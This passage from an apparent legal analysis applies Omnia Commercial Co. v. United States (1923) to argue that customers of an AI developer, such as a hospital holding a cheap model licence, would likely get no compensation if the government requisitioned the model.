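The developer's customers would have little chance of compensation under any of the three orders. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output during the First World War, and a customer lost a contract to buy steel cheaply. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and owed the customer nothing. A hospital with three years left on a cheap licence for the model would probably receive nothing either.
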